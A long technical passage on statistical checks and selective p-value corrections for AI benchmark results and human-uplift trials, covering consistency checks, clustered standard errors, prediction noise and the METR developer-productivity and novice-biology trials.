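Before correcting a p-value, a reviewer can check whether the printed figures could have come from real data. The best-known check is GRIM, which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced for psychology. It uses the fact that, for a given sample size, an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. If 40 people answer a yes-or-no question, the share who say yes moves in steps of 2.5 points, so 65.0% is possible and 66.0% is not. Of the 71 psychology articles that Brown and Heathers could check, 36 contained at least one impossible average.

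This check works well for benchmark accuracies. On 500 questions, the score moves in steps of 0.2 points, so 78.0% is possible but 78.1% isn't. On HumanEval, the steps are 0.61 points, so about five in six percentages with one decimal place are impossible. On benchmarks with more than about 1,000 questions, the check can't rule out scores unless they have more decimal places.

A score that seems impossible for the stated number of questions may be an error, but it can also result from averaging several runs, dropping some questions or giving partial credit. Any of these practices would change the standard error, so the reviewer needs to know about it before going further.

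Attila Fazekas and György Kovács's package mlscorecheck applies the same idea to machine-learning classifiers. Papers on classifiers often report several scores that depend on each other. For example, if a filter catches 90% of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20% of 400 harmless ones, its accuracy must be 82%. If the paper reports 85%, at least one of the figures is wrong or comes from different data.

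Miller's HumanEval example makes a good exercise, because its figures fail four such checks. The numbers are fictional, so nothing depends on them.

- His first table gives the two scores as 83.6% and 87.7% and the difference as −3.1 points. Subtraction gives −4.1. A later table has 86.7% for the second model, which fits.
- With one answer to each of the 164 questions, 83.6% is impossible. A model with 137 correct answers scores 83.5%, and one with 138 scores 84.1%. It would take at least six answers per question to produce 83.6%.
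- The standard error for that score is 3.2 points. For independent questions with scores between 0 and 1, it can't exceed 2.9.
- The two standard errors and the correlation of 0.64 imply a paired standard error of 2.6 points. The table has 2.1.

The difference isn't significant with either paired standard error. The corresponding figures for MATH pass all four checks.

Real papers have similar faults. The audit of *Typed Decision Models* found internal numerical inconsistencies in at least three papers. These checks take little effort, but they can only show that a table contains errors, not that its numbers are correct. They also don't provide the missing inputs, t and α0.

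### The Friedman test, where machine learning does screen

One practice in machine learning closely resembles F-screening. Researchers who compare several learning algorithms on many data sets often follow a procedure that Janez Demšar recommended in a widely cited 2006 paper, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. They rank the algorithms on each data set, with 1 for the best, and average the ranks. They then use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. They compare particular pairs of algorithms only if the test rejects the null hypothesis. Readers know about this screen because it is part of the published procedure.

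Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets. One version uses the default settings, two have one setting tuned, and the last has both tuned. Their average ranks are 3.143, 2.000, 2.893 and 1.964. With $N$ data sets, $k$ algorithms and average ranks $R_j$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right] = 9.28$$

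Demšar prefers a version that follows an F distribution more closely, with $k-1$ and $(k-1)(N-1)$ degrees of freedom:

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F} = \frac{13\times9.28}{42-9.28} = 3.69$$

The threshold for 3 and 39 degrees of freedom is 2.85, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Demšar then compares the default version with the others. The default and the version with both settings tuned differ by 1.179 in average rank, which gives a z-score of 2.42 and a p-value of 0.016. The difference remains just significant after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons.

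A reader can apply the closed form of McGough and colleagues' method to this result with nothing but the average ranks. $F_F$ is the F from an analysis of variance on the ranks. If there are no ties, the ranks always have the same total sum of squares, $Nk(k^2-1)/12$, which is 70 here. The differences between the four versions account for 15.46 of that, which leaves 54.54 as the residual. The comparison of the default version with the fully tuned one accounts for

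$$S_{\text{added}} = \frac{N(R_1-R_4)^2}{2} = \frac{14\times1.179^2}{2} \approx 9.72$$

With $p$ = 3 and $\nu$ = 39, t is 2.64 and the ordinary p-value is 0.012. $D$ is 0.082, $q$ is 0.119 and the chance that a useless difference passes is 0.038, so the selective p-value is 0.32. This comparison passed the Friedman test mostly because of the same difference that the second test examines.

The figure of 0.32 is only approximate, because Theorem 2.1 assumes independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, and ranks break all three assumptions. The ranks on each data set must add up to 10, so they aren't independent, and they can take only a few values, so they aren't normally distributed. Their variances are also unequal, because the ranks of an algorithm that nearly always comes first vary less than the others'.

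Demšar prints the ranks on every data set, so the approximation can be checked for this example. If tuning made no difference, the default and fully tuned versions would be just as likely to have their ranks swapped on any data set. Their ranks differ on 13 of the 14 data sets, by 3 on four of them, by 2 on three, by 1.5 on three and by 1 on three. Swapping or keeping the two ranks on each of the 13 gives 8,192 equally likely arrangements. Of these, 524 are significant on the Friedman test at 0.05, and in 266 of those the rank difference is at least as large as the observed one. The selective p-value is 266/524, or 0.51.

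With either method, this comparison offers no real evidence after the screen that tuning helps. But an error of this size could change the conclusion in a closer case, so a reviewer should use the swapping method when a paper has a full table of scores by data set, and the average ranks otherwise.

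## Experiments on the noise in benchmark scores

Both ways of computing a selective p-value, the regression formula and the division by α0, assume that the standard error is correct and that the observations are independent, with normally distributed averages. Benchmark data often violate these assumptions, usually in a direction a reviewer can predict.

### Why a wrong standard error matters more after the correction

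A selective p-value is the chance that a useless change does at least as well as the published one, divided by the chance that it passes the screen. Both are tail probabilities, and a wrong standard error distorts a tail probability more the further out the tail lies. Suppose the true standard error is 10% larger than the one a team used. The chance that a useless change exceeds 1.96 of the team's standard errors rises from 5% to 7.5%, a factor of 1.5. The chance that it exceeds 3.02, the cut-off for significance after dividing by the 5% chance of passing the screen, rises from 0.25% to 0.6%, a factor of 2.4.

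How much a wrong standard error distorts the selective p-value depends on who made the mistake. If the team used the wrong standard error for its own screen, the error partly cancels because it affects both probabilities. The error does not cancel if the team screened correctly and the reviewer rebuilt the standard error wrongly from the printed scores. The table gives the large-sample chance that a useless change counts as significant, with a screen at 0.05.

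| True standard error divided by the one used | Ordinary test, no screen | Selective test, team and reviewer share the error | Selective test, only the reviewer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 23% | 88% |
| 2.0 | 33% | 40% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 51% | 61% | 100% |

A standard error that is too large makes the selective p-value too large, and can make a published result appear to have failed the screen used to select it.

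### Small benchmarks and rare failures

The usual standard error and z-score rely on the central limit theorem, which says that an average over many independent questions is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 evaluations at each of four benchmark sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

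A miss rate of 7.5% is about what a standard error that is 10% too small would produce, so the second row of the table roughly shows the effect. Selective p-values from small benchmarks therefore tend to be too small. Many benchmarks are this small. Bowyer and colleagues list a mathematics competition with 15 problems and MLE Bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions.

The formula fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, because $s(1-s)$ is then zero and so is the standard error. Safety tests are especially likely to have this problem, since a good safeguard may produce no failures. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, the usual interval for its rate of harmful answers runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 3.7%.

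Suppose a model gives 9 harmful answers to 100 prompts without a safeguard and none to another 100 prompts with it. The usual standard error of the difference is 2.9 percentage points, all of it from the group without the safeguard. The z-score is 3.15, the ordinary p-value is 0.0017, and the selective p-value appears to be 0.033.

An exact calculation gives a different selective p-value. Given nine failures in total, a safeguard with no effect would leave all nine in one group 0.32% of the time and produce a split of eight to one or more extreme 3.5% of the time. Only those splits pass a 0.05 screen, so the selective p-value is 0.32/3.5, or 0.09. Both methods put the ordinary p-value below 0.05, but only the exact one puts the selective p-value above it.

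More prompts would not help if there were still so few failures. With 10,000 prompts in each group and the same nine failures, the exact selective p-value is 0.10. Because the number of failures is what matters, a safety paper that reports only a percentage should also report the count.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing two models with Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad prior belief about each model's accuracy and update it with the results. A reviewer can compute the simplest version from the two scores and the number of questions. This interval fixes the small-sample problem but does not correct for selection by the screen.

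### Questions that share a source

Questions on the same reading passage are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error. It adds the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same group, or cluster:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

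Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average over all $n$ questions. If a benchmark contained every question twice and the model gave the same answer both times, the added term would equal $\text{SE}^2$. The standard error would then be 1.41 times $\text{SE}$, which is correct because the duplicates add no information.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading-comprehension tests, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics questions, each in 10 languages. The last column of the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

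| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Suppose a team ignores the clusters and reports a gain on MGSM of 3.5 standard errors. The ordinary p-value is 0.0005 and the selective p-value is 0.009. If the true standard error is 1.88 times as large, the gain is only 1.86 standard errors, and the ordinary p-value is 0.063. The team's screen would also have passed 30% of useless changes, more than the team thought. The correct selective p-value is therefore 0.063/0.30, or 0.21.

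Ignoring clusters therefore makes the selective p-value too small, but Miller's ratios are for a single model's score. When the same passages are hard for both models, some of that shared difficulty cancels in a paired comparison, so the ratio for the gain may be lower.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked a simpler formula against real results. If each cluster has $m$ questions, the standard error grows by a factor of about

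$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school mathematics question from one template by changing details such as the numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval stayed about as wide as before, and the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

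The intraclass correlation for these templates was 0.74, so with 10 problems per template, the formula gives a factor of 2.77. Multiplying the usual standard error of 3.4 points by this factor gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.2.

Clusters matter less on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where ρ is only about 0.037. But its clusters are large. With equal sizes, each would have about 42 tasks, and the factor for the full benchmark would be about 1.6. The sizes are very unequal, so the true factor is larger. Claims about programming in general need this adjustment, but claims about only these 12 repositories don't.

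When a benchmark has very few clusters, even its item-level data cannot show how much clusters differ. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories and computed 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories. The intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and never did when the tasks came from one repository. Taking ρ from the public results of 10 other systems instead raised coverage to about 94% in both cases.

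This helps a reviewer, who can estimate ρ from other models' results without any data from the paper under review. The adjustment worked less well for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With 10 templates, the widened intervals for pass@16 covered the true score only 76% of the time.

### Sampling questions and sampling answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang calls the variation from this source prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. For the difference between models A and B, the variances add up:

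$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Wang measured data noise and prediction noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is typically larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

Error bars based on the spread between repeated runs, like those in the GSM8K paper, don't include data noise. The selective p-value is then too small, and the problem gets worse with more runs, even though the score itself gets more accurate. Suppose the data standard error is half the prediction standard error for a single run. Averaging $K$ runs shrinks the prediction part and leaves the data part unchanged, so the true standard error is $\sqrt{1+K/4}$ times the reported one. The factor is 1.5 with five runs and 2.7 with 25.

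Another mistake is to treat five answers to each of 500 questions as 2,500 independent results, when the answers to one question form a cluster. In one of Miller's examples, questions are equally likely to have any difficulty from impossible to trivial, which makes ρ one-third. The true standard error of a model's score would then be about 1.5 times the calculated one, by the cluster formula.

A reviewer can also make the opposite error by applying the formula for single answers to a score averaged over many answers per question. On HumanEval, Wang puts the standard error of a paired difference at about 4 points with one answer per question, and at 1 to 2 points after averaging away most of the prediction noise. Using the 4-point figure for an averaged score would make the selective p-value far too large.

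Averaging can make a doubtful result convincing. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. With one prediction per task, their difference on SWE-bench Verified had a z-score of 1.7 and an ordinary p-value of 0.09. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) raised the z-score to 3.5 and lowered the p-value to 0.0005.

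Lowering the temperature does not reliably reduce the total noise. Miller shows that doing so can turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging cannot remove. In Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

### How small a change a paired test can detect

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that make models cheaper to run reduce their accuracy. Many of these methods store a model's numbers less precisely, which changes few answers. The researchers compared the original and altered models question by question, using an exact one-sided sign test.

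One alteration lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B from 42.4% to 41.7% on a suite of 25,282 questions. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 0.44 points, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.036. If the result had been screened at 0.05, the selective p-value would be 0.72. With pairing, the standard error is only 0.19 points, the exact p-value is 0.00002, and the selective p-value would be 0.0003.

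The smallest drop the researchers present as significant is 0.29 points, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,282 questions. The original and altered versions of the model disagreed on about 848 questions. The original was right on roughly 453 of them and the altered version on 395, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.025.

Kübler and colleagues conclude that their tests can confidently attribute drops of 0.3 points to real damage. The evidence for this result is weaker than that suggests, because they tested 13 altered models and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.33. The evidence is much stronger for a drop of 0.61 points in another version of the same model (p = 0.00001). The paper reports results for all the models, including those with no significant drop, so none of these p-values needs a correction for selective reporting.

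A screen would make the test less sensitive. The paired standard error for the 70-billion-parameter model is 0.14 points, so an observed drop of 0.24 points is significant in an ordinary one-sided test at the 0.05 level. To stay significant after the p-value is divided by 0.05, the drop would have to be 0.40 points.

Using selective p-values also increases the number of questions a benchmark needs. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 970 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain when two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and no prediction noise. By the same formula, it needs about 1,840 questions for an 80% chance of a selective p-value below 0.05.

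Kübler and colleagues also reran the unaltered 8-billion-parameter model. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores changed when they repeated the run, switched software or used different hardware, even at temperature zero. Tiny rounding differences can build up until the model picks another word. Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points, and the tests correctly flagged none of these runs. The number of changed answers is therefore poor evidence of damage unless most of the changes lower the score.

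### Can a reviewer borrow a missing standard error?

Wang's measurements offer a replacement for the standard error of the difference, which papers usually leave out. On most of the benchmarks he studied, the paired standard error of a difference is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score:

$$\text{SE}(A-B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers would give this value. Wang explains it by assuming that both models have the same chance of answering a given question correctly, and that this chance is near 0 or 1 for most questions. He suggests using such noise levels to judge results that others report.

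Suppose a paper reports 84% for a new model and 78% for an old one on 500 questions. Applying the rule to the average of the two scores gives a standard error of 1.75 points. The gain is 3.4 standard errors, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.0006 and a selective p-value of 0.013. If the true standard error were 20% larger, the selective p-value would be 0.09. The gain stays significant only if the rule's standard error is no more than about 13% too small.

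The rule has exceptions, and the borrowed standard error can be too small or too large. Wang finds that when models score near chance on multiple-choice questions, their noise is closer to that of independent guesses. The true standard error can then be up to 1.4 times the borrowed one, which makes the selective p-value too small.

Two versions of one model at temperature zero are the opposite case, because they give mostly the same answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model with the 0.29-point drop, the rule gives a standard error of 0.35 points, but Kübler and colleagues measured 0.14. Using the rule would give a one-sided p-value of 0.20 instead of 0.025. A reviewer should check what temperature the team used before borrowing a standard error to compare a model with and without a small change.

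Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, and he did not adjust for clusters. The data do not show how noisy rates of refusal or harmful answers are, so a reviewer of a safety result would need item-level data from a similar safety test. For capability gains between different models, the noise estimate borrowed from Wang is good enough to separate the clear cases from the rest, but not to tell whether a selective p-value near 0.05 is above or below that threshold.

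### Mixed models, and why the formula does not yet cover them

A statistical model built for right-or-wrong answers can handle several of these problems together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, recommend generalized linear mixed models. A simple version for benchmark data is

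$$\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{1-\pi_{ij}} = \beta_i + u_j + v_{g(j)}$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly. The term $\beta_i$ is the model's ability, $u_j$ is how easy the question is and $v_{g(j)}$ is how easy its passage or template is. "Mixed" means that the model estimates each ability as a fixed number but treats the question and passage terms as random draws from a wider population.

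The random terms let the standard error of a difference in ability account for shared questions and shared passages. NIST applied mixed models to simulated data and to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It found that mixed models can estimate generalized accuracy correctly and measure its uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages do. This requires a well-specified model, since leaving out the passage term, for example, would bring back the error from ignoring clusters.

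The regression formula for a selective p-value does not apply to these models because it relies on a single error variance that cancels out. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is $\pi_{ij}(1-\pi_{ij})$, which changes with the difficulty of the question. The variances of $u$ and $v$ are also unknown, and holding two sums of squares fixed does not remove them. McGough and colleagues list generalized linear models as a question for future work, and mixed models would be a further step.

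A reviewer can still correct the p-value from a mixed-model comparison of two AI models if the screen used the same test. Sood's division by α0 requires only that the p-value be uniform under the null hypothesis, which is approximately true in large samples. But the approximation must be accurate for p-values around 0.0025, because the corrected test depends on them.

Screening several models with an overall test before comparing pairs is harder. With a very large sample, the regression formula approaches

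$$p_{\text{sel}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{ord}}}{\Pr\left(|Z| \ge \sqrt{C^* - (C - z^2)}\right)}$$

where $C$ is the chi-squared statistic of the overall test, $C^*$ is the value it had to reach, $z$ is the z-score for the pair and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If $C - z^2$ is at least $C^*$, no correction is needed. Suppose a paper compares four models, with an overall chi-squared statistic of 9.0 against a threshold of 7.81, and one pair has a z-score of 2.7. The ordinary p-value is 0.007, a useless difference would pass the screen 1.3% of the time, and the selective p-value is about 0.51.

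This is essentially the older chi-squared method of Heller, Meir and Chatterjee, which gave wrong p-values in McGough and colleagues' simulation with 30 observations. A benchmark with thousands of questions is a much easier case, though perhaps not if the questions are based on only a dozen passages, because so few passages give a poor estimate of the variance of $v$.

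## Randomised trials of people using AI

Some evaluations test how well people work with a model, rather than testing the model alone. Researchers randomly assign people, or pieces of their work, to a condition with or without AI, then compare how well or how fast people do the work. The difference is often called uplift. Because assignment is random, any difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of having the model.

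The regression formula suits these trials better than it suits benchmarks. The outcome is often a time or a grade, and researchers usually analyze it with a regression or a comparison of group means. Many papers report a coefficient with a confidence interval, which is enough to recover t. A reviewer then has to work out whether the result would have been reported if it had not been significant.

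### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and disallowed on the other 110. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

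The estimate comes from a regression with two predictors:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat T_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the programmer could use AI, and $\hat T_i$ is the programmer's forecast, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI. The forecast accounts for much of the difference in difficulty between tasks. The slowdown is $e^\beta - 1$.

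In a later post, METR (2026) gives the 95% interval as +2% to +39%. On the log scale this runs from 0.020 to 0.329, so β is about 0.175, its standard error is 0.079 and t is 2.21. The p-value is 0.027. (Rounding in the printed interval could put it anywhere from 0.023 to 0.032.)

F-screening would not change this p-value, because the regression would have passed an overall F-test whatever the effect of AI. By the closed form, the correction disappears once the other predictor, here the forecast time, accounts for about 2.4% of the variance. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, which suggests that forecasts account for more than a third of the variance. Those correlations use times instead of their logarithms, but a third is far above 2.4%.

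A test of the AI coefficient itself is a more realistic screen for publishing this trial than a test of whether programmers can forecast their own work. If METR would have published only a significant effect, in either direction, dividing the p-value by α0 gives 0.027/0.05, or 0.54. The correction reduces the estimated slowdown from 19% to about 5%.

### Would METR have published a null result?

METR (2025) says that as an independent nonprofit it is "free to share important results publicly". That is weaker than promising, before seeing the data, to publish any result, so a reviewer has to judge how likely METR was to publish a null result.

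Andrews and Kasy's ratio $r$ quantifies that judgement. It is the probability that a non-significant result is published divided by the probability that a significant one is. METR's selective p-value is $0.027/(0.05+0.95r)$, which is below 0.05 if $r$ is at least about 0.52.

There are decent reasons to think $r$ was higher than that. A finding of no effect would have been news, because economists had forecast a 39% cut in time and machine-learning experts a 38% cut. The slowdown was also awkward for METR, which had recently published evidence that AI systems were completing increasingly long tasks. METR also published its follow-up trial, described below, which had no significant result. The ordinary p-value of 0.027 is therefore probably closer to the truth than 0.54, though it is not strong evidence.

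The same trial's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up is much safer than the slowdown. METR considered leading with it and described the slowdown as "less statistically robust". The numbers support this judgement. A true 24% cut in time would put β at −0.274, which is 5.7 standard errors below the estimate. With an effect that size, a trial this large would have produced a significant result about 94% of the time, so the significance screen would have removed few results and the correction would be negligible.

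The evidence for a slowdown also depends on the standard error. If the standard error were 13% larger, the confidence interval would reach zero. Becker and colleagues report similar results with standard errors clustered by developer, but a somewhat wider interval with a bootstrap that resamples developers and then their tasks. The interval has to allow for the choice of developers if the claim is about experienced developers in general, but not if it is only about these 16.

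There is less reason to worry that the researchers picked a convenient analysis, because a plain ratio of average times gives a 34% slowdown, which is larger than the headline estimate from their regression. They also report several alternative analyses, including one that finds a 25% slowdown using times from screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports.

### The follow-up, and a kind of selection no formula corrects

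METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.027 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 0.17 |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 0.55 |

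The p-values are calculated from the printed intervals. Neither follow-up result could have passed a 0.05 screen, so neither needs a correction for one. (A review of AI-assisted programming, *Vibe Coding* (2026), describes the estimate for the original cohort as "essentially unchanged". In fact its sign flipped, from a slowdown to a speedup.)

METR nevertheless calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the effect has changed, because of how developers and tasks were selected rather than because of statistical significance. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment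 harder.

A selective p-value cannot correct for the missing people and tasks, because it adjusts for selection based on results and these were left out before anyone measured anything. The missing tasks were the ones where AI was expected to help most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate.

### A null result from the laboratory

Developers and governments also worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 had access to leading models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. The primary outcome was completing a sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. The one-sided p-value was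 0.759.

This trial was published without a significant primary result, so a reviewer who divided every p-value in the paper by 0.05 would be correcting for a significance filter that was not applied.

The trial could have missed a benefit from using models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

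The interpretation of one secondary result depends on what else the paper reports. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of 64 without, giving a one-sided p-value of 0.025. If the paper had published only this comparison, and only because it was significant at the 0.05 level, the selective p-value would be 1. This is because the observed result is the weakest that could have reached significance. Moving one success from the model group to the other would raise the ordinary p-value to 0.059. Dividing 0.025 by 0.05 would understate the selective p-value as 0.5.

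Hong and colleagues report results for every task, both for all participants and for regular attenders, so a reader can apply an ordinary correction for multiple tests. Multiplying the cell culture p-value by four, for the four tasks tested, gives 0.10 among regular attenders and 0.24 among all participants, up from an uncorrected 0.059 in the latter group. The researchers chose not to adjust because each task reflects a separate skill. That is reasonable for a reader who was interested in cell culture from the start, but not for one who noticed it because it had the smallest p-value.

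### When a null result is the good news

In a safety trial, the screen could also run the other way. A developer that wants to show its model is safe may prefer to publish a trial that finds no significant uplift. If results appear only when the p-value is above 0.05, Sood's formula gives

$$p_{\text{sel}} = \frac{p_{\text{ord}} - 0.05}{0.95}$$

By the same logic, a p-value of 0.06 then becomes 0.01, because only about 1% of useless models that pass this reversed screen come so close to failing it. A borderline null result is therefore fairly good evidence of uplift if the team would have withheld a significant one.

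An exact count gives 0.03 for the cell-culture p-value of 0.059, because the possible p-values are far apart. Nothing suggests that Hong's team applied such a screen, and the team's full reporting is evidence against one. But a reviewer of a reassuring safety result should ask whether results were screened in either direction.

### What registration changes

Hong's team registered its trial, including the primary outcome and the choice of a one-sided test, before participants began. It registered a detailed analysis plan later, but before the analysts knew which participants had used models.

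Registration of this kind fixes the hypothesis. Theorem 2.1 assumes that the researcher chose the coefficient in advance, and a dated plan is the best evidence that they did. In the cell-culture comparison among regular attenders, for example, a two-sided test would have given a p-value of 0.0504. Without the registration, a reader might suspect that the researchers had switched to a one-sided test to get under 0.05.

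Changes to a plan are harmless if the people making them cannot see which group they favour. Hong's team replaced its planned z-test with an exact test when successes turned out to be rare, and cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its planned value. It made both changes before unblinding and disclosed them. If it had made them after unblinding, they would have been a selection event that nobody could specify mathematically.

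Registration does not oblige anyone to publish, however, so a team can register 10 trials and write up only the one that worked. A reviewer can look for the other nine if the registry is public, but some registries let researchers keep entries private for as long as they choose. Registered reports avoid this selection because the commitment to report is made before the results are known. Only such a commitment leaves the ordinary p-value valid.

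For a primary result with METR's p-value of 0.027, the possibilities are as follows.

| What the reviewer finds | p-value to use |
|---|---|
| A commitment to publish, made before the results | 0.027 |
| A registered outcome and test, and signs that null results are half as likely to appear | 0.052 |
| A registered outcome and test, but no evidence about null results | Somewhere from 0.027 to 0.54 |
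| No registration, and several outcomes the team could have led with | None, because the screen is unknown |

A reviewer should compare the date of the plan with the dates of data collection and unblinding, then check that the headline result is the registered primary outcome. Looking for the team's other trials also helps. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one bioweapons-planning trial by Anthropic and no uplift trials by six other AI companies. A company with no listed trial may have run none, or may have run one and not published the result.

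### Very small groups

According to the Institute's summary, the Anthropic trial had groups of eight to 10 people. One group had basic internet access and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and an outside firm graded their plans. Anthropic lists the trial in its Claude 4 system card, among the evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. This suggests that Anthropic reported the trial because it was releasing the model, not because the result was significant. Anthropic also says it has run several such trials, so a reviewer should look at all of them, not only the one with the largest gain.

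The summary omits the means and standard deviations that the ANOVA version needs, but the range of sizes is enough to bound what such a trial could show. The table gives the difference between two groups, in standard deviations, that would be significant at 0.05 with nine people per group.

| Design | Ordinary test | Selective test |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Three groups, with the third mean halfway between the other two | 1.0 | 1.8 |
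| Three groups, with the third mean at least 1.2 from the midpoint of the other two | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With three groups, the correction can multiply the ordinary p-value by up to 65 or leave it unchanged, depending entirely on the third group. A paper that reports only the most interesting pair therefore omits the third group's figure, which the reviewer needs for the correction.

The table also shows how much significant results from small trials overestimate the true gap. With two groups of nine, no gap below one standard deviation can be significant. If the true gap is half a standard deviation, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least twice the true gap.

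Unequal variances are another plausible problem, because some people may use a model well while others get little from it. The ANOVA version pools the variance from all the groups. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 in the control group and 20 in each of two groups using different models, all of equal size. For a comparison of the two models, the true standard error is about 15% larger than the pooled one. The selective p-value is then too small, as in the simulation by McGough and colleagues. With only nine people per group, a reviewer cannot reliably tell whether the variances differ.

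Asking each person more questions doesn't solve this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a cohort of 10 people without a science background who completed several sets of written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Answers from one person form a cluster, as do answers to questions about one reading passage. If 10 people each answered 100 questions and the intraclass correlation were only 0.1, the standard error of the average score would be 3.3 times the value calculated by treating all 1,000 answers as independent.

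### Several groups and many outcomes

In 2024, OpenAI compared biology experts and students who could use GPT-4 with experts and students who had only the internet. GPT-4 raised the average score on a 10-point accuracy scale by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. A reviewer cannot compute a p-value from these differences without the group sizes and standard deviations, but the four-group design is an example of when an omnibus test would matter.

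If each of the four groups had 25 people, and experts and students with the same tools scored alike, correcting for a screen at 0.05 could multiply the p-value for the experts' gain by up to about 185. But experts probably score higher than students, and a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations is enough to make the omnibus test significant by itself, so a barely significant gain would need no correction. As with METR's forecasts, a strong predictor unrelated to AI makes F-screening harmless.

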